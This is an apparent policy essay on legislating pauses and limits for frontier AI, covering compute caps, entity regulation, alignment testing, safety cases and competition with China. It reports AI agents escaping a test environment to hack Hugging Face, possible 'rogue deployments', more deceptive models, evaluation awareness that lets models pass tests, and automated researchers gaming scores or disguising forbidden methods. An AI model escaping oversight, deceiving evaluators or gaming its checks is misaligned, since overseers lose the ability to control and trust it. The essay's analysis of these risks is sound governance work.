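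That claim rests on OpenAI's word. The company had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt, who took part for Redwood, writes that their work did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

Other labs face a similar risk. Between March and June, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

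An identical event would apparently not trigger the shutdown power in Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act because the bill exempts structured testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Another possible reason, according to Broadband Breakfast, is that OpenAI had not released the research model.

The gap may exist because the U.S. House sponsors' draft is dated July 13, before the public knew about the attack. The draft defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as done in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they reached another company's servers. But the draft also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

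In August, Lieu cited unauthorized hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). To make the bill cover such hacks, he could limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test and extend the bill to models that a lab uses only internally.

### How much AI research AI now does

An escape is an accident, and better security makes it less likely. Automated research is harder to address because labs want it. An unreleased model can increase the danger by helping its developers build a more capable successor at their request.

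Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's production software, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cautions that the real gain in productivity is unclear. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure for August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

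Even so, Anthropic did not think its progress had doubled in speed. It has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and its August risk report said its models had not reached it, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration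 to AI. If that is right, the scores would have risen less than a fifth faster without AI's help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other labs' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

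ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold already. An estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above 2. But it gives much weaker support than Anthropic's August report did to the view that nothing unusual is happening.

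Employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may be exaggerating, but even if the figure is accurate, the overall effect could be much smaller. If AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

People still direct the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI on its own could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year.

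The models behind this acceleration are unreleased. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had mostly not changed. Anthropic has meanwhile paused the general release of new frontier models, so its customers wait while its staff work with stronger ones, roughly as they would under a ban on release.

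A ban could even speed up this work at first, because a lab could run experiments on the chips it had reserved for customers. Over several years, the lost revenue would probably slow the work down, since customers pay for much of the hardware, but a ban of a few months would be too short to have that effect.

### What a cap on training compute would gain

A law could instead limit what a lab needs to build a stronger model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's September essay suggested possible limits on the amount of training compute, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on compute is the easiest to check, but it only slows progress, because algorithms keep improving.

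Suppose training compute grows by a factor *c* each year, and better algorithms multiply what a lab can get out of it by a factor *a*. The combined gain each year is *c* × *a*, and a 100-fold gain takes

*t* = log 100 / log(*c* × *a*)

years. With compute growing 5-fold and algorithms improving 3-fold, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, the combined gain is 15-fold a year and the wait is 1.7 years. If a law freezes training compute, *c* is 1 and the wait is 4.2 years.

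| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute frozen | Delay from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 9-fold | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |

The last row assumes that AI doubles the speed of research on algorithms, so that two years of 3-fold improvement happen in one and algorithms improve 9-fold a year. The freeze then gains less than a year. A law could make up for faster research by lowering the cap. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year, the law would have to halve the permitted compute every year to keep the wait at 4.2 years.

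A cap might speed up or slow down improvements in algorithms. Labs would have spare chips, which they could use for small experiments and for running AI systems that do research. But the benefits of some ideas appear only in large training runs, and a lab that couldn't do those runs would learn more slowly. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

The Sanders-Casar pause would set its limit well below the frontier, so it would gain more time, although labs would still have today's models. Suppose the best of those models take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 50 times the bill's threshold. A lab limited to just under 10²⁵ operations would need about 3.6 years to match them if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or 1.8 years if they became 9 times as efficient.

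### The jump after a pause

A ban on release alone changes neither compute nor algorithms. In the example with 15-fold growth, the lab would keep training new models on schedule, and the ban would delay only public access to them.

A pause in training keeps stronger models from appearing while it lasts, but the lab can still buy chips and improve its algorithms in small experiments. Suppose it normally trains a new model every six months, each a roughly fourfold step up from the last in chips and algorithms combined. After a year's pause, it has five times as many chips and its algorithms are three times as good, so its next model is a 15-fold step. After two years, the step is 225-fold. In either case, the next model puts the lab where it would have been without the pause.

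The pause still gives researchers a year or two to study existing models before anyone has the stronger ones. But the lab skips the models in between, where a new fault might have appeared in a milder form. Tests and safeguards designed for the old model may not work on one so much more capable. Customers face the same jump when a ban on release ends, but the lab's staff have already worked with the intermediate models.

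Labs might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, but they could still use them to serve customers during the pause and switch them to training when it ended. The moratorium on building data centers that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would more reliably limit how many chips accumulate. With no new chips, a one-year pause would end in a 3-fold step instead of a 15-fold one.

The law could also limit the size of each step. If a new model could have at most four times the combined gain of the last one that passed its tests, a lab would need two steps to use up one year's accumulated gains and four to use up two years'. This resembles the repeated standards that Carlsmith prefers. But regulators would have to measure improvements in algorithms as well as compute, and even the labs find it hard to compare their models' capabilities.

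A lab can also use the extra chips for safety work, as it does in Gan's model. But a lab in a race would be tempted to use them all to catch up.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide little evidence of how large such a jump would be. At 15-fold growth a year, a two-week pause would build up a gain of about 11%, too small to notice among the other differences between two models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

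Most of these difficulties arise because the law regulates one model at a time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the company instead. Its sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. The developer's duties would extend to how it trains, tests, guards and uses its models, including models it never releases.

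American law often treats banks this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drugmaker's actions usually don't make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. They think a frontier lab is more like a bank than a drugmaker.

They also consider training compute a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gained much of its skill by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training compute would not cover. A law that applied instead only to models with dangerous abilities would give labs a reason not to look for those abilities.

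Some dangers do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a spy stealing a lab's training methods, and a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons working with a weaker model that does. The Hugging Face attack, a year after their paper, supports this point. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. OpenAI had left the message board's server open to them and its own monitors switched off. An inspector responsible for OpenAI's whole research operation could have asked why the monitors did not cover these tests, but someone reviewing a model for release would have had no reason to ask about one that was never going to be released.

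A lab could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

They say they have no good answer for what happens once dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $19 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. A law with a $1 billion threshold would not cover its developer. This matters less if the law is meant to buy time at the frontier, where new dangers should appear first, but it limits how much time the law can buy.

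A law that covers the company doesn't by itself slow anything down. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the company's duties would be, and these could range from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. To delay the dangers inside a lab, a law would also need a way to stop internal work, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders or Amodei's waiting period.

Such a power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in July, OpenAI's 72 hours to report would probably have started on July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, more than a week after the break-in happened. They would have started earlier only if the signs in May had counted as good reason to believe an incident had occurred.

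The auditors might also be too slow. The FRONTIER Act calls for audit reports at least every six months, but Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months. An auditor could examine one of those models after the lab had used it to build the next two. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that labs report both at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, including starting to train a successor, whether or not they plan to release it.

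## Would the time gained produce alignment, and who could tell?

If a law stopped a lab from training its next model, researchers would have to use the time well, and somebody would have to decide when they had done enough. Neither is guaranteed, and people who want a slowdown disagree about both.

### What alignment research needs

In some sciences, time is enough to correct mistakes, because researchers can test an idea, watch it fail and try another. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, contrast this case with alignment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Alignment researchers can't safely run the decisive experiment,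 which would be to give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they study substitutes, such as behaviour in simulated settings, and have to judge what the results imply for the real case.

Capabilities researchers rarely face this problem, because they can measure a model on a benchmark and adjust its training. Capabilities will therefore tend to gain more than alignment from the same extra year of research. That is a reason to slow capabilities down, but it also means that a year of alignment research could produce many results and still leave researchers largely unsure whether models are aligned.

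Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first few years of a delay, because researchers would make the easiest gains first. After that, he thinks, the pace depends on who does the work. If the problem is hard and only people work on it, the delay would have to be very long. If AI systems do most of the work, the law has to leave them enough computing power and give researchers access to models that are capable enough to do it.

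OpenAI's Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that AI could bring an avalanche of discoveries in pretraining (the phase in which a model learns to predict text) as soon as 2027, but he doubts that alignment and monitoring would advance fast enough for labs to use those discoveries at full speed. On this view, the time gained would help only if pretraining slowed down while AI-assisted alignment research continued.

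Researchers may also need stronger models to study, as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier. Nobody could have studied GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without training it. The example also shows that alignment can get worse from one model to the next, even at a lab trying to improve it.

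Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer researchers before anyone tries to solve alignment, so they would need a different kind of pause. Copying a human brain into software might produce such researchers faster than changing human biology would. Carlsmith thinks this is still far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. A few years' delay would do little for this plan unless governments also funded a great deal of neuroscience.

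### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI can do alignment research. The researchers asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train undesirable behaviour out of other models. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

The experiment covered ten failures:

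- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)
- obeying jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. They read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's findings and continued until the scores stopped rising, up to a limit of 48 hours.

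Each method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others. Methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability were disqualified.

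On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to larger models.

They then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

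Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would on average be about five points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the scores and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

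The costs are more informative than the result of the contest. Running Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used to train the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. A shortage of human ideas no longer seems to be the main obstacle to fixing faults that people already know how to measure.

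A smaller trial was closer to what labs would need during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The score may be inflated because Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit. Still, the result suggests that an existing model can do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one.

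The experiment is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has measured, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only when a model works on its own for days. A single agent could run more than 8,700 half-hour experiments one after another in six months, but only about 36 that took five days each. More chips would allow more experiments at once, but wouldn't shorten the wait for a result that determines what to try next.

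### What a pause would have to leave running

A cap on training would barely affect most of this work. A data-center chip running at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in half an hour of training. All 1,601 methods in the experiment would together take about 10²¹ operations, far below the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10²⁵. But the trial on Opus 4.8 could be illegal if the law counted every operation already used to train the model.

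A law that stopped labs from running their most capable models would be far more damaging, because those models do the alignment research. OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face attack came close to this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many projects stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work first. This suggests the halt had interrupted some of the research it was meant to help.

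So a pause intended for alignment should restrict the training of stronger models while letting labs run their existing ones, under tight security, for alignment research. This exemption would be risky because automated researchers can cheat. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, they did so in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported results came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues think an agent more determined to cheat could do more harm.

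Bowkis and colleagues also worry about honest mistakes. Training rewards a research AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. Copies of the same model may also all make the same error. Everyone would know to continue the delay if alignment research obviously failed, but a convincing and wrong proof of success would end the delay and lead to the release of a misaligned model.

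### What a test could measure

**Behavioural tests** are the most developed option. Testers put a model in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its authority, and record what it does. These tests can change a lab's decision, as they did when they stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

The known weakness of alignment tests is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which makes a good score harder to interpret. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor. OpenAI's Pachocki expects it to increase further as models improve, and expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

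**Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle detect a model that behaves well only when watched. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI already uses classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

A classifier has to learn to detect deception from known examples. Researchers often get these by deliberately training a model to misbehave, and a fault that arose on its own might look different inside the model. If a lab then trains its model to avoid triggering the classifier, the model may learn to hide the pattern while still deceiving. If the classifier finds nothing, that shows only that the model lacks the signs researchers know how to look for.

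**Audits of training** look at how a lab made the model. OpenAI's September guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, offer a good list of things to check. Labs should review their training data, avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. An auditor could confirm all of this without asking the model anything, so evaluation awareness would not matter.

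A record of what a lab rewarded does not show what the model learned. Two models could have identical records even if one earned its high scores by being honest and the other by appearing honest. The records can also mislead, as some of the automated researchers in the experiment planned how to word their proposals so that a banned method would look acceptable. And a frontier training run involves far more data than an auditor could read.

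**Safety cases** bring these kinds of evidence together. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is only as good as the judgement used to combine its evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues expect serious mistakes in that judgement.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and it passes three tests. Each test clears every aligned model but misses one misaligned model in ten. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss a misaligned model is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that this model is misaligned falls to about 1 in 4,000. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognizing tests, three tests are no better than one, and the chance that this model is misaligned is about 1 in 40. A safety case that wrongly treated the tests as independent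 would therefore understate the chance of misalignment about a hundredfold.

Monitoring a model in use can limit the damage when these checks fail, but no monitor catches everything.

### A sample test

A legislator who wanted a clear rule might write something like this:

> A developer may release a covered model only if a licensed evaluator certifies that, in 3,000 test scenarios the developer has not seen, (a) the model never deceived its operator, evaded oversight or exceeded its authorization; and (b) the model showed signs of recognizing a test in no more than 5% of scenarios.

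This is stricter than anything in the federal bills, and an unsafe model could still pass. If a model does something forbidden with probability *p* in each scenario, its chance of a clean record over *N* scenarios is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 test scenarios. If customers gave it a million daily tasks, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator would need to run about 30,000 scenarios without seeing any misbehavior. To be as confident that it misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, the evaluator would need about 3 million.

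A lab whose model failed could also resubmit it unchanged. If the evaluator drew a new set of scenarios for the second attempt, the model would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of the two. The automated researchers cheated most often by retrying in this way, and a law that did not limit resubmissions would allow labs to do the same.

A model that recognizes tests has an even greater advantage. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it doesn't recognize as tests. If it never recognized a test, it would have almost no chance of a clean record. If it recognized 97% of the scenarios and behaved well in those, only the other 90 could expose it, and it would pass about 40% of the time. Clause (b) is supposed to prevent this, but it applies only if the model shows that it has recognized the test.

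Clause (b) might even favour the wrong model. It would fail a model that writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, even if the model then does the right thing, and pass one that notices just as often but never mentions it. OpenAI makes the related point that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A lab under pressure to pass could train its model to stop mentioning tests, which would make it harder to supervise. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for thresholds that block a model from proceeding if it recognizes too many tests, so the company will face the same problem.

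A safe model could also fail clause (a). With 3,000 scenarios, an evaluator would probably use another AI model to judge the answers. If the judge flagged one honest answer in 1,000 as deceptive, a perfectly aligned model would have only a 5% chance of having no answers flagged. People could review the flagged answers, but they would then have to decide case by case what counts as deception, and the rule would be less clear than it looks.

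Congress could easily fix some of these faults. It could require more scenarios, limit resubmissions, and have people check every failure. It could also leave out clause (b) and ask evaluators to estimate how much test recognition affected the results. But it could not fix the underlying problem, which is that good test results are weak evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

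Someone would also have to keep the scenarios up to date. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its staff might know more about current models than any agency, but if the law simply adopted its standards, the labs would be setting the rules for their own models.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

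OpenAI prefers a structured argument for safety to a pass mark. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), it wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody designed.

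Checking a model before its training run continues improves on the timing of a test at release, because the check could have applied to the unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face attack. However, The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment within the lab or to customers.

The lab's own managers would be the judges. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it harder for one impatient executive to push a run through. But all the reviewers work for the same company and are likely to share its assumptions and its interest in going ahead.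 A law could give an outside body the same veto.

A safety case can also succeed without showing that a model is aligned. OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolating models from the internet and restricting what they can reach. That is a sensible argument for a training run, as long as the isolation works. It does not apply to release, when the model gets access to customers' files and accounts. If Congress required safety cases without saying what they had to prove, a lab could satisfy the law at the training stage through isolation and access restrictions, and alignment research might not advance.

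### A date, a test or a finding

The main ways a law can end a delay are to set a date, specify a test, or have experts decide. The table compares how each would work in a few situations, assuming the date is one year away.

| What happens | Fixed date | Fixed test | Expert finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers succeed after six months | Labs wait another six months | The delay ends, if the test can detect success | The delay ends once the experts are convinced |
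| Research makes no progress | Training resumes anyway | The delay continues | The experts can extend the delay or call it useless |
| Labs train models to pass the test | No effect | The delay ends too early | The delay ends too early only if the experts are fooled |
| A new kind of fault appears | No effect | The test misses it until somebody rewrites it | The experts can take it into account |

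A fixed end date suits a short delay with a definite task. The automated researchers did a good deal in 48 hours, so three months might be enough for a lab to reduce a list of known faults. Nobody knows how long it will take to verify whether a model has hidden aims, so a fixed date is a poor fit for that work.

A fixed test gives labs a clear target, but the measure can quickly go out of date. Under Pachocki's proposal, for example, labs would stop at an agreed perplexity until they could show a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. He reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to emerge at around 0.68 to 0.70.

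Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the figures, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

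Evaluators could check monitorability, OpenAI's preferred condition, by planting bad behaviour and counting how often monitors find it. But a model could pass and still be misaligned, because the test would only show that people can catch a misaligned model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that applying any such standard will require some judgement.

Experts can exercise that judgement openly. They could notice that a model scored well because it recognized the tests, or accept more risk if labs outside the law were catching up, which Carlsmith thinks a good system should allow. But nobody can easily check the experts' judgement. When OpenAI paused its largest training run in August, it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It restarted the run ten days after announcing the pause, and outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether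 the evidence was sufficient.

The best arrangement is probably to require a panel of experts independent of the labs to publish a decision every six months, with the test results it relied on and the reasons of any member who disagreed. The law would also have to specify what happens if the panel is deadlocked. If the delay continued by default, a divided panel could prolong it indefinitely, and if it lapsed, a few members could end it by refusing to agree. Requiring Congress to renew the whole system after a few years would limit how long a deadlocked panel could prolong the delay.

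The question put to the panel matters as much as its membership. Cautious experts may never say yes if asked whether a model is safe. Carlsmith's reasoning about the downsides of delay suggests asking instead how much another six months would reduce the risk. By his figures, the minimum reduction that would justify the extra delay is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points. Experts would find the reduction hard to estimate, but they could use what the previous six months had achieved as evidence. Progress in detecting faults that researchers used to miss would be a reason to continue. If researchers had only raised scores on tests that models can recognize, more time on the same work would be hard to justify, and the panel would have to say whether different research, better tests or access to a stronger model might help more.

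## Would labs abroad slow down too?

A national law slows only the labs it covers. If a panel delays American models by six months to give researchers more time, foreign labs have those six months to catch up. One of them could take the lead, and it might be less careful than the labs it overtook.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. Trump made the same argument more briefly when he rejected Amodei's September essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Amodei calls this the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed answer, concluding that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead.

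### How far behind Chinese labs are

American labs have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months, and ChinaTalk estimates six to seven.

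In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that made these figures look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in one set of coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers, found that K3 was well behind the best American models in hacking. K3 took full control of its target in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

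Some reports express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Gaps this small are consistent with a lag of several months, because two models can score almost the same on a test that is fairly easy for both.

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models finds a shorter lag of four months since January 2026, but it covers open models from every country. For Chinese labs, seven months is the best single estimate, and anything from four to nine is defensible. All these figures compare released models. Anthropic has several stronger models it has not released, so the gap between the labs' internal models may be wider.

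### Delays of 3, 12 and 24 months

Suppose a law stops American labs from training stronger models while Chinese labs carry on. The table shows when Chinese labs would reach the level where the American labs stopped.

| Length of the pause | If Chinese labs need 7 months | If they need 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 4 months after it ends | 10.5 months after it ends |
| **12 months** | 5 months before it ends | 1.5 months after it ends |
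| **24 months** | 17 months before it ends | 10.5 months before it ends |

The second column uses ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs closely. They follow by training their models on the answers of American models (distillation), adopting methods that American labs have already shown to work, buying similar training data, and sometimes benefiting from stolen secrets.

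In a real pause, the answer would lie between the two columns. Chinese labs could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up, but would then have to make further progress on their own. A three-month pause therefore looks safe. A one-year pause would probably let Chinese labs catch up, though perhaps not get far ahead, and a two-year pause does not look safe.

American labs might regain the lead quickly, because capability can jump after a pause. But the world's most capable model could be Chinese for some months, which is what opponents fear.

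American labs would keep more of their lead by slowing down than by stopping. If Amodei's 90-day wait lengthened a six-month development cycle to nine months, they would lose four months of progress a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last 21 months, even if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

A law that delays only the release of models might not shrink American labs' lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese labs gain about six months by following American labs. If American labs held their models back six months longer, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap would stay roughly the same.

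This helps the case for release laws, but many Chinese labs publish their weights, so a ban on releasing an American model postpones misuse only until an open model of similar ability appears. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

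### A law that binds one lab of two

In the two-lab example, suppose lab B is abroad and the law makes only lab A hold back. If B ships, A earns 8 and B earns 68. If B also holds back, it earns 45. The American government cannot fine B, but it can reduce what B earns by shipping. It would have to reduce the 68 by more than 23, or about a third, for B to earn more by holding back.

One way to impose that cost is to close the market to foreign models that have not met the same standard. The European Commission can already restrict or recall foreign models in the EU. But 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most of them give their best models away, so Americans could still download the weights under a ban. A sales ban would protect A's customers at home more than it would slow B down.

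Congress could also write a law that suspends itself if rivals do not follow. B would then earn at the rate of 68 a year until the suspension and 30 afterwards, because A would ship too. If a fraction *f* of the year passes before the suspension, B earns

30 + 38*f*.

This is less than 45 only if *f* is below about 0.39. The clause would therefore deter B only if the government noticed and acted within about 4.7 months.

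Such a clause would be easy to apply to a public release but hard to apply to secret training. It would also free American labs from the safeguards just when the race was closest. That would be no worse than having no law, but alignment researchers would lose their extra time when they might need it most.

The trigger has to be a measured lead, because Chinese labs are already racing. CAISI publishes suitable measurements. The measurements should not come from the American labs, which would gain from a suspension. Congress would also have to choose a threshold for the lead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would put off a slowdown forever.

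### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei wants to widen the lead over China before slowing down. His September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

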